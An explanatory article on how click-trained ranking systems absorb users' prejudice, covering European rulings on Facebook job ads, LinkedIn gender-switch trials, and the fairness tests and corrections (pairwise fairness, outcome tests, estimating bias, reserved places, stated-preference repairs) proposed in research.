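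Two European rights bodies, neither of them a court, have ruled on how Facebook shows job adverts. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated indirectly by gender when showing vacancies to Dutch Facebook users, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. The complaint came from the campaign group Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation. On 10 October 2025, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached the same conclusion about Facebook in France, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports. The watchdog gave Meta three months to explain what it would change. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

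Neither authority accepted learning from users as an excuse. Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without good justification, even if nobody intended it. A model that favours men for some jobs because men clicked on similar adverts fits this definition rather well. According to CNN's Dotto in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the Dutch Institute went further and held that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent the stereotyped results. On that reasoning, a company that trains a model on clicks is responsible for checking what the model has learned.

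The legal position in the United States is less clear, because the settlement ended the housing case before a court could rule on such a defence. In an earlier lawsuit, Facebook had instead claimed immunity as a publisher of other people's content, arguing that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues call this misleading, since their own adverts reached skewed audiences that they hadn't asked for. The 2021 audit by Imana and colleagues weakens another possible defence, that differences in delivery merely reflect differences in qualifications.

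### The gender switches on LinkedIn

In late 2025, women on LinkedIn started changing their profile gender to male to test whether more people would see their posts. They called the experiment #WearthePants.

In a test reported by The Independent, two women and two men posted the same text at the same time. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, yet the men's posts had much higher reach and engagement. Other women then tried presenting themselves as men. Fortune (2025) reports that Lucy Ferguson changed her name for 24 hours and got 818% more views than in the previous seven days, and that Rosie Taylor's reach rose 220% after she changed only her gender setting. But Cass Cooper's visibility fell, which she attributed to race as well as gender because her profile now presented her as a Black man.

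Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, replied that its algorithms don't use age, race or gender to determine how visible a post is. According to The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, the company said its systems rely on "hundreds" of other signals.

A model that never receives a person's gender can still be biased, because it can infer gender from proxies, as LinkedIn's researchers showed with simulated candidates. And if members engage less with women's posts, a feed trained on engagement can learn to show fewer posts of the kind women tend to write.

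Davis (2025), in *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?*, reports that heavy users had complained for months about falling reach. LinkedIn had also recently begun using large language models to help select posts for the feed, much as it does in its job search and people search. Such models can respond directly to the topic and style of text. In one of the best-known trials, Megan Cornish's views rose 399% in a week after she switched her gender, but she had also used ChatGPT to rewrite her profile in more assertive, stereotypically male language. If the feed caused the increase, it could have been responding to the wording alone.

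The trials can't establish the cause, mainly because nearly all of them compare one person's posts with the same person's earlier posts. Reach on social media varies greatly between posts, and a single popular one can multiply a week's total. People who saw a jump also had more reason to announce it than people who saw nothing. Many of the posts appeared while the experiment itself was a popular topic, which could have attracted readers whatever the author's gender. AFP had one of its reporters switch and her reach rose, but it too compared the result only with the week before.

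The first trial avoided some of these problems by having four accounts post the same text at the same time. However, the accounts differed in their followers, history and how their readers usually respond, and four accounts are far too few to average out these differences.

Even a reliable increase would have more than one possible explanation. When a woman changes her name and photo, readers see a man and may click more because of their own bias, which would lead the feed to show the post to more people. Taylor's version is more informative, because a gender setting that readers don't notice can affect reach only through LinkedIn's software. To learn much from it, researchers would need hundreds of volunteers who switch only that setting, in randomly chosen weeks, and report every result.

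## How can a biased label be detected when the label is also the yardstick?

A company that runs a ranker has much better data than outside auditors, including every score, list and click. But most of its tests compare the ranking with the clicks, so a ranking that reproduces a bias in the clicks can pass.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women appear equally high in employers' searches for candidates, and half of each group are suitable for the job. The employers click on 40% of the suitable men, 32% of the suitable women, and nobody else. The men get 200 clicks and the women get 160, so β is 0.8.

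A model that learns these click rates perfectly gives suitable men a score of 0.40, suitable women 0.32 and everyone else 0. It is calibrated for both groups, meaning that among people with the same score, the share who get a click matches that score. An engineer who compares the women's scores with the women's clicks will find no error.

Studying the log more closely doesn't reveal the bias. On a hypothetical second site, 500 women look suitable on paper but only 400 are, because the other 100 lack something that employers notice and the log doesn't record. Employers there click on 40% of suitable people of either gender. The women again get 160 clicks, so the model again gives the women who look suitable a score of 0.32. The two logs are identical, even though only the first site's scores are unfair to women.

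Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias as a mismatch between the recorded label and what developers really want to predict, when the mismatch differs between groups:

P(label = truth | women) ≠ P(label = truth | men)

On the first site, clicks match suitability for 70% of the men (the 500 unsuitable ones and the 200 who got a click) and 66% of the women. Nobody can calculate these percentages from the log, so Li and colleagues conclude that data alone can't establish label bias. (The definition also has a flaw. On the second site the figures are 70% and 76%, although employers there treat everyone alike.)

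### Tests that trust the clicks

Merit-based fairness compares each group's exposure with its relevance. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, give a common formula:

(women's exposure / women's relevance) ÷ (men's exposure / men's relevance)

A result of 1 counts as fair. If the site measures relevance by clicks, women should get 160/360, or 44%, of the exposure. If they get 50%, the result is 1.25, and the site appears to favour women.

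The measure can still reveal when women get too little exposure. A ranker that sorts these 2,000 people by score fills the first 20 pages of 25 with men, while the clicks justify far more exposure for women. An engineer who followed the measure would raise women's share of exposure only to 44%.

Google researchers proposed a different test, pairwise fairness. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, take pairs of items where the user clicked one and not the other, and calculate how often the model ranks the clicked item higher:

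P(clicked item ranks above unclicked item | group of the clicked item)

This probability should be the same for both groups. The researchers compared only clicks that led to similar engagement afterwards, so that clickbait didn't count as much as something the user valued. In the inter-group version, each pair has one item from each group. To avoid position bias, they showed some users two randomly chosen relevant items in second and third place, in random order.

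Researchers tested a large live recommender for bias against a sensitive group that made up about 0.2% of its items. When they compared pairs of items, one from the group and one from outside it, the model was 35.6% more likely to rank the clicked item higher if it came from outside the group. They then retrained the model with a penalty for any correlation between a clicked item's group and how well the model ranked it. The advantage fell to 2.6%, and overall engagement didn't change in most live experiments.

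Before the change, the model followed the clicks, ranking each group's items first about as often as users clicked them, but it still failed the test. Beutel and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can fail, and the hiring example shows how. In pairs of one man and one woman where only one gets a click, a model that predicts click probabilities perfectly ranks the clicked man first every time but the clicked woman first only 62.5% of the time, because it is wrong whenever an employer picks a suitable woman over a suitable man.

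The second site produces the same two percentages, so they are not enough to establish that employers are prejudiced. The test can also miss prejudice that takes another form. Suppose employers treat 400 of the 500 suitable women exactly like men and ignore the other 100, whose photos show a headscarf. Women still get 160 clicks. The model gives the 100 women a score of 0, and the two percentages become 86% for men and 81% for women. Most of the gap disappears because women who never get a click never appear in the calculation as the clicked candidate.

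### Swapping neighbours

Two other tests build on an idea the economist Gary Becker published in 1957. If a bank holds one group to a higher standard, members of that group who only just qualify for a loan should repay it more often than other borrowers who only just qualify.

Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, apply this to neighbours in a ranking. If a ranker is trying to put the people with the best outcomes first, then for every rank k and every combination of groups:

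average outcome at rank k − average outcome at rank k + 1 ≥ 0

If women in fourth place regularly do worse than men in fifth, swapping them would improve the results, so the ranker must be overrating women relative to men. To check for this, an auditor needs only people's ranks, groups and outcomes.

The researchers tried this on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that notified members about vacancies. They ranked the top 11 candidates by score for each of about 193,000 jobs. At all ten ranks they compared, men placed directly below women had better outcomes than those women, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. Men placed above women also had better outcomes, as expected from their higher rank. The algorithm was therefore underrating men, and a direct check of its scores confirmed this. LinkedIn has since retired that version.

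The outcome combined whether the member applied and whether a recruiter paid attention to the application. If recruiters pay more attention to men than to equally qualified women, men's better outcomes partly reflect that preference, and raising men's scores to match those outcomes would build the preference into the algorithm.

The test can also miss a small bias, because the person in fourth place should normally be somewhat better than the person in fifth. Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023), in *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, propose a more sensitive version for companies that can see the scores. The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, compare people in the same search whose scores are almost equal. For women, the measure is the average of

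woman's outcome − man's outcome

over all pairs in which the man's score is higher by no more than a small amount, ε. The ranker is nearly indifferent between the two, so the average should be close to zero. A clearly positive average means that the ranker undervalues women.

Comparing people within the same search can reveal a bias that an ordinary calibration check hides. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of 0.30. In popular searches, women get clicks 45% of the time and men 40%. In unpopular searches, women get clicks 25% of the time and men 20%. If a quarter of the women and half of the men appear in popular searches, both groups get clicks 30% of the time overall. The model therefore looks calibrated for both groups, even though it undervalues women relative to men in every search.

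Korevaar and colleagues demonstrated their measure on film ratings from MovieLens. Users gave documentaries 0.278 stars more than other films that the model had scored nearly the same, so the model undervalued documentaries. Adjusting the scores separately for each genre to match users' ratings as closely as possible reduced the gap to 0.066 stars. NDCG was about 0.959 before and after the adjustment, so an engineer who watched only NDCG would have missed the problem.

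All of this works well when the outcomes are sound. We can see what happens when they aren't by comparing the click-predicting model with a hypothetical second ranker that identifies every suitable person correctly and gives them all the same score.

| Test on the first site's clicks | Ranker that predicts clicks | Ranker that treats suitable people equally |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy when a man / a woman gets the click | 100% / 62.5% | 80% / 81% |
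| Outcome test: suitable woman directly above suitable man | Never happens | The man gets more clicks, by 8 points |
| Matched pairs of suitable people: women's click rate minus men's | No pairs with similar scores | −8 points |

The ranker that copies the employers' prejudice passes the outcome test and matched-pair calibration, while the fair ranker fails both by appearing biased against men. The fair ranker scores higher on pairwise fairness, but it would also score higher on the second site, where it would overrate women.

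### Helping the wrong group

Li and colleagues show how misleading such a measurement can be. They used US census data in which about a third of the men and a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000. A developer might treat this income label as a sign of skill. To create a stand-in for the true labels, the researchers changed some women's labels until the same share of women and men had positive ones.

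They then trained a model on the original labels, using a method that chooses which people to label next, with the aim of keeping the model accurate and fair. The model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against the original labels, and the gap narrowed as they added data. Against the corrected labels, it was less accurate for women, and the gap widened. An engineer with only the original labels would have concluded that the model was less accurate for men and that the method was fixing the problem.

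They found a similar reversal with 1,471 tweets that crowd workers had checked for offensive language. The model appeared more accurate on tweets in African American English when scored against the recorded labels, but less accurate when scored against more careful ones.

The researchers deliberately made both experiments hard cases. They made up the true labels in the first, and in the second they used the label from the most biased available worker for each tweet. The models also sorted items into two classes instead of ranking them. The experiments therefore don't show how often a fairness measure picks the wrong group, but a ranking measure based on the same labels has no protection against this error.

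### When can fairness rest on a relevance score?

Balagopalan and colleagues list five conditions that a relevance score should meet before a site uses it to share out exposure:

- **Credibility:** better items get higher scores.
- **Consistency:** the scores settle down as the training data grows.
- **Stability:** retraining the model gives roughly the same scores.
- **Comparability:** if one item or group is twice as relevant as another, its score is twice as high.
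- **Availability:** every item has an unbiased score.

They tested scores learned from simulated clicks on two artificial datasets and a set of Wikipedia articles, after correcting for position bias. The scores met the first three conditions but not the last two. The correlation between the scores and the true relevance of individual items was only 0.09 to 0.27, below the 0.3 that the researchers required. (The failure on availability is less worrying. It partly reflects a comparison between continuous scores and whole-number grades.)

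The group averages were about right. For the Wikipedia articles, the ratio between the two groups' relevance was 1.02 according to the scores, and the true ratio was 1.04. But the simulated users had only position bias and favored neither group, so their clicks contained no social bias for the model to learn.

In the hiring example, the ratio would be 0.8 instead of 1. The scores would still be consistent and stable, and still rank stronger female candidates above weaker ones. Comparability between groups is the condition a biased label is most likely to break, and checking it requires the true relevance, which a real site doesn't have.

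The researchers also ask whose benefit a score measures. An employer's click reflects what the employer values, while a jobseeker may care more about reaching employers who would hire them. More accurate measurement can't settle which of these interests should determine who is shown to employers.

### Evidence from outside the log

To tell the two hiring sites apart, an engineer needs evidence of suitability that doesn't come from the employers' clicks.

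**Later outcomes** are the most direct evidence of a biased label. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes confirmed hires as the ultimate goal of a job recommendation system, although the system's models predict views, clicks and applications. The paper's method measures fairness to the people who receive recommendations, so it wouldn't detect bias against ranked candidates. Hires can also be biased, because an employer who skips women in the search results may also turn them down at interview. How well people do the job, or whether they are still there after a year, depends less on that employer's first impression.

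With this kind of outcome, matched-pair calibration can detect bias in the clicks. If β is 0.8, a woman has to be 25% better than a man to get the same click score, so women should do better at work than men with equal scores. On the second site, women and men with equal scores should do equally well.

In a 2019 study described by Li and colleagues, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used US health care algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less than equally ill white patients. The algorithm therefore put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. It could have predicted costs perfectly and still done this, so finding the bias required comparing its choices with how ill the patients were.

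Later outcomes arrive slowly, exist only for people who were hired, and can also be biased. If managers mark women's work down by 20%, the expected 25% lead disappears (1.25 × 0.8 = 1) and the test detects no bias.

Stated preferences, as in the audit of Facebook's News Feed, are quicker to collect but still take a lot of work per user. They can show that a ranker is more biased than its users' considered opinions, but they can't reveal a prejudice that users also express in their ratings.

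**Randomised names** can test for bias in either people or the model. Fictitious CVs can show bias in employers' clicks, but only in a large experiment. Reliably detecting a difference between 40% and 32% takes about 560 profiles per group, and a 6.5% relative gap like the Swiss one (40% against 37.4%) takes about 5,500. Because bias can vary between occupations, researchers may need that many profiles for each occupation.

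Swapping names in the profiles a model scores is much cheaper, but it misses bias that works through proxies such as career breaks or women's colleges. In tests that use swapped documents or paired adverts, the two versions may not be equally useful or interesting to both groups.

**Assuming equal distributions** requires no extra data. This method assumes that men and women are equally suitable on average, so it attributes any gap in their clicks to bias. That gives the right answer on the first site and the wrong one on the second. Li and colleagues made the same assumption when they changed the census labels. The assumption is most convincing when group membership has no plausible connection with relevance, and less so when earlier discrimination has already affected people's education or experience.

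**Inspecting the labels** means having people judge a sample again, more carefully. For the tweets, the better labels came from a majority vote of at least three workers who were told to consider context instead of reacting to particular words. This method suits relevance grades better than clicks, because graders have written rules that a second person can apply, while an employer's click doesn't record the reason for it. Judging again is expensive, and the second set of judges may share the stereotypes of the first.

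### Language models as gender detectors

Researchers have usually measured gender bias in text search by counting words such as "he" and "woman". *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this method fails. In a passage about a nine-year-old patient, a mother has trouble managing her son's hair. The patient is a boy, but a word count treats the passage as neutral because it contains both "his mother" and "her son".

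Mousavian and colleagues ask a language model to label each passage male, female or neutral. Their measure, Class-wise Weighted Exposure, combines the exposure of neutral passages with the difference in exposure between male and female ones. They report that it agrees with human judgments better than earlier measures do, both on the Grep-BiasIR documents and on MS MARCO passages that they had people label.

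This describes the list better but doesn't test the relevance labels behind it. A passage about a boy's hair counts as male even if it is the best answer to the query and nobody involved was prejudiced. The measure aims for equal exposure, so it in effect assumes that passages about men and women deserve equal exposure. It also depends on what the language model classifies as biased, so the researchers check whether models recognise male and female stereotypes equally well.

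### Can "leakage" measure social bias?

Gong and colleagues, whose 2026 framework corrects for position and trust bias, also try to measure how much bias remains in what a ranker learns. They call this leakage, and they prove a limit on the harm it can do:

|ideal loss − loss on logged clicks| ≤ 2 × L × √(½ × D)

Here L is the largest possible loss on one example. D measures how far people's behaviour is from an ideal, such as everyone looking at every result. If D is zero, training on the logs is as good as training on ideal data.

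In principle, an engineer could account for social bias by including in D how much employers' decisions depend on a candidate's group. But it's hard to define the ideal, which is how employers would click if they weren't prejudiced. Shuffling the results can't reveal this, although it can reveal how they would click without position bias.

Mutual information, the quantity behind the leakage measure, can be used to measure how much information a click gives about a candidate's gender. In the hiring example, it is about 0.002 bits per candidate on both sites, because their logs are the same. Training a ranker until its scores contain no information about gender would remove the prejudice on the first site but a real difference on the second.

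### Unknown groups and little time

Nearly all these tests require knowing who belongs to which group, and companies often don't know. Beutel and colleagues knew the group of only a small percentage of items, so they couldn't use any correction that depends on each item's group during ranking. Their training penalty needs this information only for the sample of pairs it uses.

The shortage of demographic data is worse for pairs of candidates. If a site has gender data for a random 10% of candidates, it has that data for both candidates in only 1% of pairs. People who choose to disclose their gender or race may also differ from those who don't.

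Guessing the missing information makes bias look smaller, as in the advert audits. If a site guesses gender wrongly for 15% of the candidates in the hiring example, the candidates it labels as men get 194 clicks and those it labels as women get 166, so β appears to be 0.86 instead of 0.8. Correcting for this is harder if the error rate differs between groups.

Engineers at large companies seem to use simpler methods than the ones above. Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 people in 2022, and all of them said they spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. They mostly wrote their own measures, starting from intuition and earlier projects, and typically created more than five new ones per project. Half had trouble reusing colleagues' older measures because nobody had documented them properly. Some had thousands of groups to consider, and legal teams told them which sensitive attributes they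 couldn't use to build their models.

Specialist fairness teams usually joined only after a model was live. Participants found it hard to test a recommender before launch because they couldn't predict how users would react. One participant described repeatedly correcting a model with new data from its users, and admitted that this risked confirming existing bias. If those users are prejudiced, each correction can make the model reflect their prejudice more closely.

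### The tests compared

| Test | What it treats as the truth | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration by group | Clicks | Predictions that are too high or low for a group | Bias in the clicks |
| Merit-based exposure | Each group's average clicks | Less exposure than the clicks justify | Clicks that understate relevance |
| Pairwise fairness | Clicks on random pairs | Clicked items that rank too low | Good items nobody clicks, or why click rates differ |
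| Outcome test | Outcomes of neighbours in the list | Large bias relative to the outcomes | Small bias, or bias in the outcomes |
| Matched-pair calibration | Outcomes at nearly equal scores | Smaller bias relative to the outcomes | Bias in the outcomes |
| Later outcomes | Job performance or staying in the job | A higher bar for one group | Bias in appraisals, or the quality of people nobody hired |
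| Stated preferences | What users say they want | Rankings more biased than users' opinions | Prejudice that users also state |
| Randomised names and swapped documents | Both versions are equally good | Reactions to the name or word | Bias that works through proxies |
| Equal distributions | Groups are equally relevant | Any gap between groups | Whether the gap is justified |
| Inspection of labels | A second, more careful judgment | Careless or hasty bias | Stereotypes the new judges share |
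| Gender labels from a language model | The model's reading of each text | Lists dominated by one gender | Whether the imbalance is justified |

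## Can the labels be corrected, and what must be assumed?

If engineers know a group's propensity β, they can correct clicks for prejudice as easily as for position. Candidate B, whose name put some recruiters off, had 350 clicks after the correction for position. Dividing by B's β of 0.7 gives 500, the same as for the equally good candidate A. But the click log doesn't contain β, so engineers have to estimate it or find a correction that works without it. Both require assumptions that they can't confirm from the log.

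### Estimating β

Moving candidates up and down the list reveals position bias but not β, because a candidate's group stays the same at every position. To estimate β, Vardasbi and colleagues assume that true relevance has the same distribution in both groups, and look for the value that makes the two sets of scores match. If three women score 0.16, 0.32 and 0.48 and three men score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, dividing the women's scores by 0.8 makes the sets identical, so the estimate is 0.8. Real scores never match perfectly, so they try many values and keep the one that gives the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

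They argue that equal distributions are the only reasonable starting point unless there is good reason to think the groups differ. They apply this assumption to many queries pooled together, so women can be stronger for one job and men for another as long as the differences even out. Applying it to each query would mean that every group deserved equal exposure in every list, even where one group had better candidates.

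Pooling also reduces noise. In tests on Yahoo's web search data, the method needed about 10 queries when β was 0.8 and about 100 when β was 0.6. With fewer queries, it overestimated the bias and made the ranking worse than no correction.

The pooled queries should have a similar β, which for gender on the Swiss job site would mean pooling each occupation separately. The method still helped when β was 0.6 for half the queries and 0.8 for the other half.

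The table shows some of the results. As before, an exposure ratio of 1 means that the target exposure is undistorted.

| Data | True β | Estimated β | NDCG before / after | Exposure ratio before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR web search | 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.780 / 0.966 | 0.627 / 0.926 |
| Yahoo web search | 0.6 | 0.626 | 0.885 / 0.988 | 0.641 / 0.941 |
| Indian entrance exam | 0.6 | 0.547 | 0.970 / 0.985 | 0.600 / 0.901 |
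| Indian entrance exam | 0.8 | 0.727 | 0.989 / 0.991 | 0.799 / 0.906 |

Rankers trained on the corrected labels improved too. With a β of 0.6, NDCG on new queries rose from 0.580 to 0.645 on Yahoo, almost matching the 0.649 from unbiased labels. On MSLR it rose from 0.265 to 0.309, compared with 0.320 from unbiased labels.

These are good results, but the researchers created the bias with the same multiplication that the method reverses. The web search data may also make the estimate easier. On MSLR, the undervalued group's true relevance was 2.2 times the other group's on average, so the assumption was badly wrong, yet the estimate was close. MSLR's relevance grades take only five values, so the two sets of scores probably match only when β is about right. Click rates on a real site vary continuously and wouldn't provide this help. The correction failed in two of the 32 web search set-ups,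 where the undervalued group's true relevance was only 0.3 times the other group's.

### When the groups really differ

The exam estimates are too low because the method treated the real gap in marks as more prejudice. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) uses the same data and gives average marks of 30.79 for men and 21.24 for women, on totals that ran from −86 to 424. Vardasbi and colleagues rescaled the marks to run from 0 to 1, which makes the averages about 0.23 and 0.21, a women-to-men ratio of 0.92. Multiplying the true β of 0.8 by this ratio gives 0.73, almost exactly the estimate.

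Dividing by 0.727 instead of 0.8 leaves each woman's score 10% above her actual exam result, so she ranks above men who did up to 10% better. The published exposure ratio of 0.906 seems to be calculated so that an error in either direction gives a value below 1. Here, women's target is about 10% too high. This error is still smaller than the original 20% shortfall, but if nobody had been prejudiced, the method would presumably have estimated a β of about 0.91 and introduced a bias against men.

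Whether this is an error depends on what the exam measures. Celis and colleagues point out that fewer girls than boys attend primary school in India and that many girls have to leave early, so they expect a woman to do better at college than a man with the same marks. If they're right, some of the extra 10% is deserved, but we can't tell how much from the marks.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, estimate β from a different kind of record, the history of whom an employer hired. They also assume equal distributions, and they need to know how unequal talent is. In their main model, talent follows a power law, in which the share of people with a potential of at least t is

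P(potential ≥ t) = t^−(1+δ)

With δ = 1, a quarter of people reach 2 and one in a hundred reaches 10. A smaller δ makes very high values more common. If equal numbers of men and women apply for each job and women get 39% of the offers, the estimated β is 0.80 when δ is 1 and 0.74 when δ is 0.5. The estimate therefore depends on δ, which the hiring record doesn't contain.

Comparing several judges can reduce the assumptions needed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) includes a method that estimates a separate group bias for each person who compares pairs of candidates. If one recruiter consistently prefers men in pairs where another prefers women, we can tell that their biases differ without assuming anything about the candidates. An assumption about the candidates is needed only to estimate the bias the recruiters share. The method also assumes that each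 judge's bias is constant, although a judge might disregard group when a candidate is outstanding.

### Reserving places

Some corrections don't need β. The Rooney Rule, named after a 2002 policy of the US National Football League, requires employers to interview at least one candidate from an underrepresented group. Supporters say it offsets prejudice, while critics say it forces employers to interview weaker candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated when each side is right.

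In their model, a committee picks two finalists, and its β for women is below 1. The rule changes the list only when both finalists would otherwise be men, and then the best woman replaces the second-best man. The average quality of the finalists rises if she is better than him on average in those cases.

The simplest case is a committee that always puts every man above every woman. If r is the number of women who apply for each man, reserving a place raises quality when

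r > (δ / (1 + δ))^(1+δ)

With δ = 1, the threshold is 0.25. The table, calculated from their formulas, covers the case where 100 men apply, with potential scaled so that the best man's is 1.

| Women who apply | Best woman | Second-best man | Change in the finalists' total | The rule helps if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | +33% | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | +14% | 0.35 |
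| 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | Never |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.50 | −12% | Never |

The last column covers committees that undervalue women without ignoring them, and its values are surprisingly low. The average gap on the Swiss job site corresponds to a β of 0.94 and the largest to 0.81. At either level, the rule would lower quality even if as many women applied as men, because a mildly biased committee that picks two men has usually picked the right people. With a β of 0.8 and equal numbers of applicants, the woman the rule adds is better than the man she replaces only 33% of the time.

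A different distribution of talent reverses this result. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when potential has an upper limit and equal numbers of men and women apply, reserving one of two places for a woman always raises average quality if there are enough applicants. With 100 of each and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best woman averages 0.99 and the second-best man 0.98. Even a small discount to her score would usually give him the place, so the rule helps, but the gain is tiny.

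So the case for the rule depends partly on the job. Power laws describe scientists' citations and performers' sales fairly well, but in many ordinary jobs one person can be only so much better than another. The rule is also more likely to help when the shortlist is longer, because if reserving one place helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more.

### Rules for a whole ranking

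Celis and colleagues extend the idea to rankings by setting a minimum number of women in the top k places for every k. A constant β doesn't change the order among women, so a site that knew which places women deserved could fill those places with women in order of their biased scores. This would produce a perfect ranking without the site needing to know β.

Under the equal-distribution assumption, if half the candidates are women, about half of any top k should be women. For example, three men have true scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and three women have true scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.6. If β is 0.6 for the women, users value them at 0.57, 0.45 and 0.36, so the top four contains all three men and only one woman, and their true scores total 3.05. Requiring at least one woman in the top two and two in the top four raises the total to 3.30, the highest possible.

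The researchers prove that this works almost perfectly for long lists when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In simulations with the exam marks, requiring a minimum share of women, up to their share of the candidates, also raised true quality. When there was no bias, the requirement lowered true quality only slightly unless the minimum was very strict.

However, two groups with the same average score can have different proportions of high scorers. The researchers also simulated admission to India's top engineering colleges, raising women's marks by a formula until their average equalled men's and treating the result as true ability. Women were about 25% of the candidates, but men's marks were more spread out, so a larger proportion of men had very high marks. As a result, the best minimum share for women was 15%, and minimums above about 19% lowered quality. A site that checked only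 the averages would have set the minimum too high.

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) found that reserved places can also improve selection when quality estimates are noisier for one group than for another, even if nobody undervalues the first group. Estimates could easily be noisier for workers with few reviews.

### Using the clicks that remain

Another rule, *equal opportunity*, uses the clicks that an undervalued group did get. It requires a model to select the same share of the positively labeled people in each group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the model that is most accurate on biased labels while satisfying this rule is also the most accurate on the true labels.

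In the earlier hiring example, 500 men and 500 women are suitable, but employers click on 200 of the men and 160 of the women. With room for 500 people, a model that predicts clicks picks all the suitable men. Under equal opportunity it has to pick 250 men and 250 women, and nobody needs to know that β is 0.8. This works because the 160 women who got clicks are a random sample of the suitable women, so the model can still learn from them which women to select, even though there are too few of them.

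Like pairwise fairness, the rule wouldn't protect women in headscarves if employers ignored only them. On the second hypothetical site, where a fifth of the women who look suitable aren't, the rule would admit about 50 unsuitable women. The proof also requires labels that aren't too noisy and a large unaffected group. It covers only particular kinds of bias, so it doesn't contradict the warning from Li and colleagues that fairness rules based on biased labels may fail.

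According to *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023), *equal opportunity* usually requires a lower score threshold for the undervalued group, so the software needs data on who belongs to that group. Lal and colleagues' method doesn't need this data at the ranking stage. They train one model to predict a candidate's group from the other features, then penalise the ranker if its scores correlate with those predictions. In their simulation, this reduced the bias that the ranker learned from prejudiced users.

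The simulation suited this remedy because the difference between scores revealed the group, and the ranker could ignore that difference without losing any information about who qualified. If fluency in German revealed the group and the job required German, the penalty would remove useful information.

There is some evidence that such rules can improve accuracy as well as fairness. *Fair Pairs* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2024) tested ways of building a ranking from biased pairwise comparisons. Two methods that took group membership into account reduced the bias and brought the rankings closer to the true order. In another simulation, *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) found that selecting both groups at equal rates lowered measured quality by less than 6% when one group's scores had been multiplied by 0.7. That loss was measured with the biased scores, so the loss in true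 quality was probably smaller, and there may have been a gain.

None of these rules controls what employers do with the list. Celis and colleagues warn that a prejudiced manager can interview the women and hire none of them, and *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) notes that a fair shortlist doesn't guarantee a fair result when people make the final choice. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) studies the more hopeful possibility that committees become less biased as they see the strengths of candidates they used to overlook. Such learning would have to overcome preferences like those that persisted in the TaskRabbit experiment.

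### Asking users what they want

Agan and colleagues propose two repairs that use information about users instead of an assumption about the groups. They haven't tested either one.

The first needs a small survey. Some users say how much they want to see each item, and the site converts their answers to the same scale as clicks. A model then learns to predict the gap between the two from the item's features, and the site adds the predicted gap to its ordinary score:

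corrected score = predicted clicks + predicted (stated preference − clicks)

If users say they want two kinds of post equally but click on one 6% of the time and the other 5%, the correction adds one percentage point to the second kind. The site doesn't need to record anyone's group, because the correction can use whatever inputs let the ranker learn the bias.

If both predictions were perfect, the clicks would cancel out and the site would rank by stated preference. The repair is useful because the gap between clicks and stated preferences may be easier to learn from a small sample than the preferences themselves. But it removes every difference between the two, including those caused by clickbait or by people commenting on a close friend's dull posts. It also assumes that the stated preferences are free of prejudice, or at least that the site is willing to act on any prejudice they contain.

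The second repair is for sites without such a survey. It compares a hasty behaviour with a more deliberate one and extrapolates to a decision made with no haste. Suppose a questionnaire gives likes a haste score of 6 and comments a 3, and out-group posts get 6% fewer likes and 4% fewer comments than in-group posts. A straight line through these two results reaches a 2% gap at a haste score of zero. The site would treat that 2% as the users' real preference and correct likes for the other 4 percentage points.

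This correction makes the strong assumption that haste is the only reason the two gaps differ. On the Swiss job site, the ethnic gap appeared in contacts but hardly in viewing time, so the line would slope the wrong way and the correction would make the ranking more biased than the contacts themselves.

Switching to a different label has similar problems. Replacing stars with thumbs can hide real differences as well as prejudice, and it doesn't always remove the gap. Stated preferences have their own problems. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users about each tweet collected from their feeds. Compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's ranking showed angrier tweets and more hostility towards the other political side. It also made users feel worse about that side, and they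 didn't prefer the political tweets it chose.

The researchers then built a feed from the tweets that users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the users' own politics.

### What companies have tried

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a live system close to the first repair. Each day, Facebook asks a random sample of people watching short videos to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict these ratings from the main ranker's predictions, and the final ranking formula includes its score.

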